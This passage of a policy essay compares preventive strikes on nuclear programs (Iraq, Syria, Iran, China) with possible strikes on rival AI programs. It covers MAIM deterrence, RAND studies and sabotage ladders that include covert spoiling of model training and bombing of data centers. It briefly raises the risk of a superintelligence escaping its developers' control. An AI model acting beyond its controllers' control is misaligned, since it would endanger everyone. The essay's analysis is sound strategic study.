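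Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of rivals that pursue nuclear weapons, gives some support to this worry. Schub finds that the risk of conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a rising state that is still weak in conventional forces. The dominant power can then be more certain of winning and expects smaller losses. Many theories of war predict the most danger later, when the rising state is about to catch up with its rival. If Schub is right, the states attacked are disproportionately those least able to defend themselves.

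This also counts against the claim that the threat of retaliation does not deter strikes. Attackers that mostly pick weak targets are avoiding retaliation, even if a model that groups attacks with cases where states considered attacking cannot detect this pattern.

Selection might also bias the record in the other direction. Attackers may concentrate on the most determined proliferators, who would rebuild quickly after any raid. Iraq's reaction to the Osirak raid could be an example. A less determined government might give up after a strike, so the record may understate the effect of striking one. But neither Iraq nor Syria had a well-protected or widely dispersed program when Israel bombed it, so the bias towards easy targets seems more important for the two peacetime cases.

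### The strikes since 2000

The first study's data end in 2000, so later strikes are a fair test of its findings. Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007, fits all three factors: it had fought several wars with Israel, was a dictatorship, and had interests that conflicted with Israel's.

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also thought an attack was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, possibly had secret ones, depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and had the skilled people to rebuild.

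The first forecast held for thirteen years and then failed. By then the relationship had changed, since Israel and Iran had openly attacked each other's territory in 2024. That violence came before the strikes on nuclear sites, which can be read as support for the theory. But a theory that predicts such strikes only after two states have begun fighting gives a potential target very little warning.

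The second forecast has been more accurate. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but left most of the enriched uranium, and American agencies estimated the delay in months. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a paper from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, credits Israel with attacking and "incapacitat[ing]" all three programs. That is fair for Syria, but Iraq went on to build a larger program, and Iran still has material for about ten bombs. The campaigns against Iran were also neither clearly peacetime raids nor clearly wartime attacks, because the attackers started wars and hit the nuclear sites along with many other targets. The second campaign, aimed mostly at those other targets, had the typical result of a wartime attack.

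The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 even though Iran was almost certain to retaliate, so the prospect of serious harm does not always stop an attacker. By contrast, nobody attacked North Korea before it tested its first bomb in 2006, though it had every characteristic that should attract a strike: it had fought a war with the United States, was extremely autocratic, and had interests plainly opposed to Washington's. The three factors identify rivals at risk but poorly predict whether or when somebody will strike.

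The history between two states and the nature of the rival's regime change too slowly to explain the timing of strikes. The United States had the same history with China under Lyndon Johnson as under Kennedy, and Mao ruled throughout, but only Kennedy pressed for ways to stop China from getting the bomb. Rachel Whitlark's article "Nuclear Beliefs" offers an explanation that the statistics leave out. She argues that leaders come into office with beliefs about what would happen if nuclear weapons spread, and that these beliefs determine whether they consider force at all. A review of her article for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, contrasts this with the older view that an expected shift in power pushes every leader towards war. Her account would also explain why Begin worried so much about losing the 1981 election to Peres.

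## Did prosperity make states less willing to strike?

The individual cases give little support to the idea that prosperity makes states less willing to strike. Optimists about great-power relations often argue that rich countries have too much to lose from war, which implies that a prosperous government should tolerate a rival's weapons program rather than risk wrecking its own economy by attacking. Fuhrmann and Kreps's three factors do not include income, so they don't settle the question. The best evidence for the optimists' view comes from the 2026 war with Iran, but even there the fear of economic loss affected how the war went, not whether it started.

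### Incomes of attackers and targets

The table gives rough incomes per head on the scale of the Maddison Project, which compares countries over long periods. The unit is the international dollar at 2011 prices, which adjusts for inflation and differences in living costs, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains. The figures for Iraq and Syria are so uncertain that only a range makes sense. The project's series ends in 2022, so the last row uses that year's level.

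| Decision | Potential attacker | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | United States, 17,000 | Soviet Union, 5,000 | Held back |
| 1964 | United States, 20,000 | China, 1,000 | Held back |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, 8,000 | China, 1,000 | Held back |
| 1981 | Israel, 18,000 | Iraq, 6,000–10,000 | Struck |
| 1982–87 | India, 2,000 | Pakistan, 2,000 | Held back |
| 2007 | Israel, 28,000 | Syria, 4,000–8,000 | Struck |
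| 2025 and 2026 | United States, 58,000 | Iran, 16,000 | Struck |

Israel in 1981 was about as rich per person as the United States had been in 1953, yet Begin attacked and Eisenhower did not. The United States was nearly three times as rich per person when it bombed Iran as when it chose not to strike China. The two poorest potential attackers, India and the Soviet Union, both held back.

The table does not show that wealth makes governments more aggressive. It covers only four potential attackers, and incomes rose over time in all of them, so a later strike will usually come from a richer state. Rich states can also afford better aircraft and intelligence. In June 2025, only the United States had a bomber and a bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. Poorer states have attacked too, as Iran and Iraq did during their war in the 1980s. Still, the table is not what one would expect if prosperity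 strongly restrained states from striking.

An attacker also can't judge from the income gap how much harm the target can do in return. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had less than a third of America's income per head but could probably have overrun Western Europe. Iran had a little over a quarter of America's income per head when it choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

### The reasons leaders gave

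The next table sets out the main reasons on record for and against each strike, and where economic gain or loss comes in.

| Decision | For striking | Against striking | Economic gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–50 | Coming Soviet bomb, war expected anyway | Too few bombs, loss of Western Europe, morality | Indirect, through limits on military budgets |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1953–54 | Shrinking lead, endless arms race | Soviet retaliation, chaos after a victory | Prominent, as a reason for war |
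| United States and China, 1963–64 | Chinese influence, spread of the bomb | Wider war, short delay, political damage | Not prominent |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Border fighting, growing Chinese arsenal | Long ground war, American disapproval | Unknown |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National survival | Condemnation, chance of a French solution | Minor |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | Pakistani bomb | Retaliation, condemnation | Not prominent |
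| Israel and Syria, 2007 | National survival | Syrian retaliation | Not prominent |
| United States and Iran, 2026 | Iranian bomb, growing missile force | Retaliation, talks still under way | Prominent, as a reason for a truce |

Nobody in these cases seems to have proposed a strike to get richer. Economic loss is prominent in two of the eight rows. Eisenhower saw it as a possible reason to fight, and Trump gave it as a reason to stop fighting. No leader in any of the eight said he would have attacked if not for the damage to his country's economy.

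The lack of discussion of economic damage in the records is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the surviving American papers come from soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers, who had little reason to write about trade. Soviet leaders left few accessible records of what they discussed in 1969. Officials may also have taken economic damage for granted when they wrote about "a wider war", since everyone knew it would be ruinous.

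Concern for prosperity may also have helped keep the United States from acquiring the means for a preventive war. Truman held down military spending before 1950, partly because he feared deficits and inflation, and his small budgets help explain why he had so few bombs and bombers. But he was not weighing an attack when he set those budgets, and he abandoned them once the Korean War began.

### Eisenhower's arms race

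Eisenhower's memorandum of September 1953 complicates the optimists' view, because in it he considered war as a way out of a ruinous arms race. The more a government values its prosperity, the more it minds paying for deterrence year after year. In the simple rule for striking, b × (q0 − q1) × L > C, the cost of that arms race is part of L, the loss from a rival's bomb. With the earlier invented values, b = 0.8, q0 = 0.6, q1 = 0.3 and L = 100, the left side is 24, so a C of 30 would rule out an attack. If living with an armed rival adds 40 to L, the left side rises to 33.6 and the attack looks worthwhile.

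Nitze's team had been more optimistic about the economy in 1950. They argued that the United States could build far larger forces and still raise living standards, as it had during the Second World War, so they saw rearmament as an affordable alternative to war. Three years later Eisenhower, who saw much the same Soviet danger but was less confident about the economy, considered going to war.

Eisenhower soon found a cheaper way to defend against the Soviet Union without attacking it. In October 1953 his government adopted NSC 162/2, a security policy that aimed to meet the Soviet threat while avoiding serious damage to the American economy. It relied more on nuclear weapons and less on large armies. Military spending fell from about 14% of national income in 1953 to about 10% a few years later, and the economy kept growing. Eisenhower's fear of economic ruin turned out to be exaggerated,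 but a president who feared it more, or who had found no cheaper policy, would have had a stronger reason to attack.

### Why greater wealth can leave the decision unchanged

Suppose a country becomes twice as rich and would therefore lose twice as much from a rival's bomb (L rises from 100 to 200) and from a war (C rises from 15 to 30). The left side of the rule doubles from 24 to 48, which is still above C, so the decision doesn't change. Wealth discourages a strike only if C grows faster than L. In this example, C would have to exceed 48, 1.6 times the assumed 30, to change the decision. Powell's model gives a similar result because it measures the damage from war as a share of what the two states have. If that share stays the same, the size of the economy doesn't matter.

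C might grow faster because a rich economy depends on ports, power stations, insurance and foreign suppliers, and a war can disrupt all of these without destroying much. But a rival's future weapons would threaten the same assets, which raises L. Wealth also pays for better bombs, which lower q1 (the chance that the program succeeds after a strike), for air defenses, which lower C, and for a lasting deterrent, which makes waiting safer. I see no general reason why one of these effects should outweigh the others.

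The rule also counts only the losses the attacker cares about. A war can cause severe losses worldwide but fairly small ones for the government that starts it, and in 2026 most of the economic damage fell on other countries.

### What the 2026 war cost

About 20 million barrels of oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz every day before the war, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war*. Iran effectively closed the strait after the attack of 28 February. On 30 March Brent crude, the main international benchmark, traded at around $112 a barrel, more than 55% above its price just before the war. The National's *All roads from the war lead to higher prices and slower growth* (2026) also quotes the International Energy Agency calling the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market.

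The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that month that every sustained 10% rise in the oil price could add 0.4 percentage points to global inflation and reduce output by 0.1% to 0.2%. By that rule of thumb, a lasting 55% rise would add 2.2 points to inflation and reduce output by about 0.6% to 1.1%. The world produces well over $100 trillion a year, so even the lower figure would be a loss of more than $500 billion. Atlanta Black Star's *'Not the Man I Voted for'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put its spending on the war at roughly $29 billion for the first eleven weeks, though outside analysts thought the true figure was higher.

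The world economy did better than many people feared. In April the IMF described a severe case in which global growth would fall to 2%, close to what it regards as a global recession (Ziady and Yang 2026, *Economists at IMF issue stark warning*). By October it expected growth of 3.1% for the year, although the conflict had kept oil above $100. The IMF credited strong investment in AI with offsetting the energy shock (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Oil markets also adjusted. Producers outside the Gulf pumped an extra 2 million barrels a day and owners of stored oil released another 4 million, but consumption still had to fall by about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter.

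The average hides large differences, as the IMF's October forecasts in The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026) make clear.

| Economy | Forecast growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kuwait | −16.7% |
| Qatar | −15.6% |
| Bahrain | −11.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | −3.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3% |
| Japan | 0.7% |
| Euro area | 1.1% |
| United States | 2.3% |

The war did not cause all of this, but the growth forecast for the United Arab Emirates had fallen by 7 percentage points since April. The IMF expected the United States, which had started the war together with Israel, to outgrow most other rich economies, while its Gulf partners were heading for recessions deeper than most countries ever experience. The IMF also warned that low-income countries remained vulnerable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of ‘split’ outlook*.

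Investors began to doubt the Gulf's future too. After Iran hit data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain, the head of the American power company Constellation asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out (Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*).

Americans felt the war's economic effects. Gasoline cost 28.4% more in April than a year earlier, and inflation reached 4.2% in May, its highest since April 2023, according to NDTV's *Ratings Pressure, Israel Rift*. In a CNN poll, 75% said the war had hurt their finances.

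### Did the cost end the war?

Prosperity did not stop the war with Iran from starting in February 2026. Military planners had discussed an Iranian closure of the Strait of Hormuz for decades, so the danger was already known. On 12 May, with the strait still closed, a reporter asked Trump how far Americans' finances were motivating him to make a deal. "Not even a little bit," he answered, according to ABC News' *Trump says 'I don't think about Americans' financial situation' in Iran negotiations* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump Says He Doesn’t Care “Even a Little Bit” About People’s Finances* has a fuller version, in which he said that keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon was the only thing that motivated him.

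Five weeks later Trump signed the preliminary deal and gave almost the opposite explanation. "I didn't want to see economic catastrophe," he told reporters in France, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s fears about economy undercut US leverage in Iran talks*. Hindustan Times' *Trump Explains Why He Cut a Deal With Iran*, a column that attacks the deal as a surrender to economic pressure, reports that he spoke of a worldwide depression and said he did not want to be another Herbert Hoover, the president during the crash of 1929. It also reports his warning that oil reserves would run out in about four weeks.

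Trump had some reason to exaggerate his fear of a depression. The terms were generous to Iran, with Bloomberg Economics judging that ten of the fourteen points favored Iran and only one favored the United States. Averting a depression is a better excuse for such terms than losing an argument with Congress. He also gave a military reason, saying that even two more years of bombing would not open the strait. But admitting the economic fear hurt him, since Iran learned how to put pressure on him in the next round of talks. People don't often invent a weakness like that, so I think the fear was real. This is the clearest case in the record of economic loss holding back an attacker.

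The restraint did not last. By 25 June oil was back at its pre-war price, which relieved the pressure that had produced the deal (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds*, 2026). In July Trump ruled out an agreement and threatened more strikes, and oil rose by more than 6% (Al-Monitor, *Oil soars more than 6% as Trump rules out Iran deal*, 2026). In August he suspended planned strikes at the request of Iran and other Middle Eastern countries, and the price fell again (Al-Monitor, *Oil falls 5% after Trump calls off Iran strikes*, 2026). In mid-August he said he would "never apologize" for the war (CNN, *Trump downplays financial toll of Iran war on Americans. Here's the latest*, 2026).

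La Gaceta's *Irán endurece Ormuz, pero el petróleo sigue en baja* reported that Brent had dropped below $90 by late November, partly because traders expected more supply from elsewhere, and that Trump was saying strikes could resume after New Year. In December the price was back near $95. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* estimated that the market was still losing about 5 million barrels a day, including 2 million because of the American blockade of Iran. America's emergency oil reserve had fallen to its lowest level since records began in 1982. The same analyst saw no clear evidence that the White House was pursuing a diplomatic solution.

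The economic damage helped bring about a truce of a few weeks and may have discouraged large strikes before the congressional elections in November, but it did not end the war. Part of the reason may be that consumers and producers adapted, which made a long conflict more bearable than the first months had suggested. The AI boom probably helped too, since it kept growth up while energy was expensive. In this case, prosperity gave the American government more room to continue the war.

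### Two rich states that trade with each other

None of these cases tests the optimists' argument where it is most plausible, between two rich states that trade heavily with each other. The United States had an embargo on China in 1964 and traded little with the Soviet Union. Soviet trade with China had almost disappeared by 1969. Israel was formally at war with both Iraq and Syria, India and Pakistan bought very little from each other, and American sanctions had cut off most trade with Iran long before 2025. The closure of the strait hurt the United States by raising the world oil price, not by ending sales to Iran.

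The absence of strikes between rich trading partners is therefore not reassuring, because no such pair in the record has faced the decision whether to strike a rival's nuclear program. If twenty pairs had faced it and none had struck, we could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a strike was below about 14% per pair. Without any such cases, we can't put an upper limit on that chance from the record.

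Rich trading partners have mostly been allies, so it is hard to tell whether trade or the alliance kept the peace between them. Close ties can also give a government ways to stop a program without a strike. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to a bomb, and threatened to withdraw support if they refused. Both backed down, at least for a time. The United States had this leverage because they depended on it for protection as well as trade, far more than it depended on them. Two equal rivals would not have the same leverage over each other.

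Studies of trade and war cover many more countries, though they mostly deal with other kinds of conflict. In "The Classical Liberals Were Right" (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of states that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri, in a 1996 article covering 1870 to 1938, found that close economic ties more often went with conflict. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because states that expect to fight tend to trade less. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for this in "Trade Still Follows the Flag" (2004), they found that conflict reduced trade but did not find that trade reduced conflict.

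The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations of future trade matter more than the current amount of trade. A state that depends on imports and expects to keep getting them has a good reason to stay at peace. If it expects to lose them, its dependence becomes a reason to fight soon. His best-known example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. If Copeland is right, a government that restricts trade to slow a rival's rise may also remove one of the rival's reasons to stay at peace.

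The closest precedent for a preventive strike between rich trading partners is Germany and Russia in 1914, although neither was rich by modern standards and the result was a general war instead of a limited strike. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports, but German leaders were still more willing to risk war because they wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger.

Powell's condition suggests why trade might prevent small conflicts but fail in cases like this. A declining state fights only if war would destroy less than Δ / (1 + Δ) of the benefits, where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning. If that chance is about to rise by 5 percentage points, a war that destroys more than about 5% of the benefits isn't worth fighting, and lost trade alone could be enough to keep the peace. If it is about to rise by 40 points, war has to destroy about 29% to deter the state,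 and in the model the loss is permanent. Even Kuwait's forecast contraction in 2026 was well short of that. Most disputes in the statistical studies involve threats or skirmishes over fairly small stakes, so they are weak evidence of how two trading partners would behave if one of them expected a sudden and lasting loss of power.

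## Would a state have reason to strike a rival's AI program?

The nuclear record includes no pair of rivals like the United States and China. They have the world's two largest economies, they trade heavily with each other, and each could come to believe that the other is about to gain a sudden and lasting advantage in AI. Each also has enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other, so an attack would risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not face when it struck Iraq and Syria.

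Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end of the range and two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, at the low end.

### The case for expecting attacks

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

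Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it might develop weapons that nobody else could resist, and an uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger everyone. Other states would therefore rather disable the project than wait for the result. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

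The fear that a state will lose control of its AI has no real counterpart in the nuclear cases, since nobody worried that an Iraqi bomb would act by itself. This fear applies even to allies, whose good intentions offer little reassurance if they cannot control what they build. But a government that might lose control of its AI has its own reasons to stop, and good evidence of the danger might persuade it to. Evidence is less useful when the fear is of a rival's future power, because it cannot make the rival's promises about that power enforceable.

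Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, from spying to war. The table's last column gives the closest case from the nuclear record.

| Step | What a rival might do | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how far a project has come | U-2 flights over China |
| Covert sabotage | Use hackers or insiders to spoil the training of an AI model | Stuxnet |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center's cooling or power supply | None |
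| Physical attack | Bomb data centers | Osirak |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI | The 2026 war with Iran |

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, since a state could use the lower steps first. These steps have a small C in the simple rule for striking, so a government might take them on weak evidence. Covert sabotage of an AI project is therefore much easier to imagine than an air raid on one, and a forecast that combines the two is a poor measure of the risk of war.

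### Would the threat keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to be stabilizing, because a government that knows its bid for dominance will fail has little reason to make one. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar result for nuclear programs that holds only if the rival can see the work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the stability of such a standoff likewise depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's program and can sabotage it.

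The threat of sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one that bids for AI dominance may lose only its AI project. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bid costs 20 and success is worth 100. The bid is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 80%. If success is worth 1,000, that chance has to be above 98% to deter the bid. So the more valuable a government thinks superintelligence is, the harder that government is to deter with sabotage alone.

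Supporters can correctly answer that sabotage would still stop the project even if the threat of it had not deterred the rival. But the two states would then be repeatedly attacking each other's projects, which most people would not call stable. Threats of more severe action would deter more but carry more risk.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into three claims: China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China is willing to sabotage the project for that reason, and the United States would back down in response. Each claim is plausible, but the argument holds only if all three are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it (again an invented figure), the chance that all three were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

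Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who doesn't. They also expect it to be temporary, because as hardware and algorithms improve, a project may need fewer chips and become harder for rivals to notice. But they accept that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so these objections don't support racing.

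### Burdette and Demelash's study

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same theory as the research on nuclear programs and ask how it applies to AGI. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables. They fit fairly well into the simple rule:

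- The first is the expected shift in the balance of power: how large, how fast and how lasting it would be. This determines much of L, the loss from a rival's success.
- The second is how well different kinds of preventive action would work, which is the difference between q0 and q1.
- The third is what those actions would cost, or C.
- The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, and it also raises L.

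The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give the first state to build it a lasting lead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark concludes that the danger depends largely on whether leaders believe in AGI. Advisers who persuade leaders that AGI matters could therefore also persuade them that it is worth fighting over.

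Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios of how these pressures could lead to war. They find that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The second finding may seem odd, since a state that is about to fall behind has more to fear. The simple rule shows how it could still be right. With invented numbers, compare a state that lacks AGI with one that already has it:

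| | Preventing a rival's monopoly | Preserving one's own |
|---|---|---|
| b, chance that the rival's program is a real threat | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| q0 − q1, effect of a strike | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| L, loss if the rival succeeds | 100 | 60 |
| Value of striking | 12 | 21.6 |
| C, cost of striking | 25 | 15 |

The first state would lose more if its rival succeeded, but it cannot be sure that AGI is possible or that the rival is close. The second state knows that AGI is possible because it has built one, and it may be able to use its AI to find targets and limit retaliation. In this example, only the second state attacks.

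The result depends heavily on C, however. If having AGI did nothing to reduce the danger of nuclear retaliation, C might be 25 for both states, and neither would attack. LawAI, an organization that studies AI and law, describes the opposite possibility, in which a country with the only AGI could set vast numbers of AI experts to work on weapons and might then be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. But the country would still have to test and build the weapons those AI experts designed.

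### The American monopoly as a test

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, compares the American position in those years with that of a leading power whose rival is about to develop AGI, and notes that American leaders held back because war would have been so costly.

Truman's refusal to attack the Soviet Union fits the finding that war is unlikely, but one case cannot show whether states fight more readily to preserve a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. Burdette and Demelash's variables explain the refusal quite well. An attack would have brought heavy losses and would not have preserved the monopoly for long, and it did not seem urgent while Truman expected the American lead to last.

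The Middle East offers more support for the comparison. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Osirak and al-Kibar, so it was protecting a regional monopoly. Egypt planned a 1967 attack on Dimona that might have kept Israel from gaining that monopoly, but canceled it. The main exception is the Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant in Norway, which were meant to stop Germany from getting nuclear weapons first, but the Allies were already at war with Germany.

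These cases suggest that a nuclear monopoly leads to attacks only when the holder can strike with little risk of heavy losses or retaliation. Israel could attack because it had a better air force and its targets could do little in return. Its nuclear weapons played no direct part in the raids. The United States had no comparable advantage over the Soviet army in 1948.

A state that had just developed AGI might resemble the United States in 1947, which knew how to make atomic bombs but had only 13. To turn AGI into military dominance, the state would need time to build weapons and put them into service. If its lead lasted only a few months, a rival might have AGI before the weapons were ready. If the lead looked likely to last ten years, the state would have little reason to hurry an attack. The dangerous case is in between, when the lead lasts long enough to produce an advantage but the government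 expects to lose it soon.

AGI could make that case more common than it was with atomic bombs. AI can help with AI research and perhaps with manufacturing, whereas a bomb does not help scientists design the next one. A state with AGI might therefore turn knowledge into usable forces much faster than the United States did. How much faster is one of the main disagreements between the two sides of this debate.

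### When would a state attack?

A government that wanted to stop Osirak could treat the reactor's startup as a deadline. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, see no similar moment for AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their objection that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one.

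Rehman and colleagues think this would make both sides watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". A government that does not know when the last safe moment will come has reason to act early. It also has reason to hurry its own project, because a state that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block an attack, in which case the threat would fail when it was most needed. They also doubt that either country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, because there would be so many targets.

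Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfectly sharp red lines and that rivals can clarify theirs in advance. They would draw the most important line at AI systems that do AI research without people, because progress could then become too fast for anyone else to keep up.

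This is a sensible place for a line, but a rival would struggle to judge from outside how much of the work of building AI people still do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in it. Uranium is much easier to assess, since inspectors can measure that it is 60% enriched, yet governments still disagreed about when Iran's program justified an attack. AI has no equivalent measure, and according to Rendall and colleagues, existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

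Mazarr doubts that a single decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks many of its benefits will take years to become usable. In Powell's model, such a slow shift gives each side time to adjust and makes war less tempting. Mazarr's prediction could be wrong, and he accepts that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change how both governments see the race.

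### Is the waiting the dangerous part?

Sarah Kreps, who compiled the data on nuclear strikes with Fuhrmann, worries less about AGI itself than about the period before it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that states in this period know too little about their rivals' capabilities and intentions, so they may attack by miscalculation. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because it would shorten the uncertainty and give everyone similar expectations.

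Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden programs supports part of Kreps's argument, but in Powell's model a faster shift in power also strengthens the motive to attack. Suppose a slow race lasts five years and has a 1% chance of war each year, for a total risk of about 4.9%. A fast race that lasts one year but has an 8% chance of war is more dangerous, despite the shorter period of uncertainty. Kreps could be right that a faster race is safer only if speed does not raise the yearly risk too much.

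Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because companies and governments neglect safety when they race. He also doubts that competition encourages the transparency that Kreps wants. A government with a small lead usually has more reason to hide its progress than to publish it.

Uncertainty may also discourage attacks. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which reproduces the summary of a study on preventive responses to AGI, notes that leaders may avoid great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. George W. Bush and Olmert reacted in opposite ways to much the same evidence about Syria's reactor, so the effect of uncertainty probably depends on what a leader fears most.

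### Would AGI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's theory of the commitment problem helps explain why a state might attack a rising rival. But in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that AGI would enable a country to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build a perfect defense. Nobody could test such a system under real conditions, and the enemy could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers disconnected from networks and other ways of delivering its bombs. Even a state that gained huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

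If Fearon is right, L is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues assume, because a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race could still protect its survival. Robert Johnson made a related argument about China's bomb in 1963. Fearon's argument also implies that C stays high for the state that wins the race, since its rival can still retaliate, so both states would have less reason to strike.

A nuclear deterrent does not completely remove a state's motive to strike a rival's AI program. The state could keep its deterrent and still lose markets, allies and influence, or suffer cyberattacks too small to justify a nuclear response. In Fearon's original theory, such losses can be enough to cause a war, but they would have to be very large to justify risking a nuclear war.

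Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons could attack. Fearon expects a different danger, which is that individuals and small groups might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or undermine other societies. A preventive war between the United States and China would do little to reduce that danger.

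### Resilience and restraint

A government can make its own program harder to attack instead of threatening to attack a rival's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, but they do not promise that their strategy would win the AI race or slow it down.

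In the simple rule, resilience raises q1 and so makes an attack on the United States less useful. The other half of the strategy reduces American fears. If the United States can defend itself against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, L falls, and the United States has less motive to attack. Rideout's main advantage over MAIM is that it reduces both sides' temptation to attack without requiring either to make threats.

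The weakness of dispersing and protecting AI facilities is that it takes years, and a rival may want to attack before the work is finished. Rubio made this argument about Iran's missiles. Protecting an AI project also doesn't by itself make the AI safe, and MAIM's supporters can object that if both countries protect their projects, neither can stop the other from losing control of an AI.

Mazarr recommends both resilience and restraint. Among other things, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, somewhat as India and Pakistan did for their nuclear facilities in 1988. He does not expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

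Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They describe two obstacles. Any penalty for breaking the promise might look trivial compared with what the United States could gain once it had overwhelming power. Its intentions could also change with a new government, as they did over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

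One solution would be for the United States to make it hard in advance for itself to attack later, even if it wanted to. It could also instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or use hardware to limit what those systems can do. Patell and Guest consider several such ideas speculative. They are more hopeful if the rival is uncertain about the threat, as it probably would be, because a small change in its beliefs might then be enough to prevent a strike. With q0 − q1 = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 10, a rival that sees a 40% chance of a real threat values a strike at 12, which is more than C, so it attacks. If reassurance lowers that chance to 30%, the value falls to 9, which is less than C, and the rival holds back.

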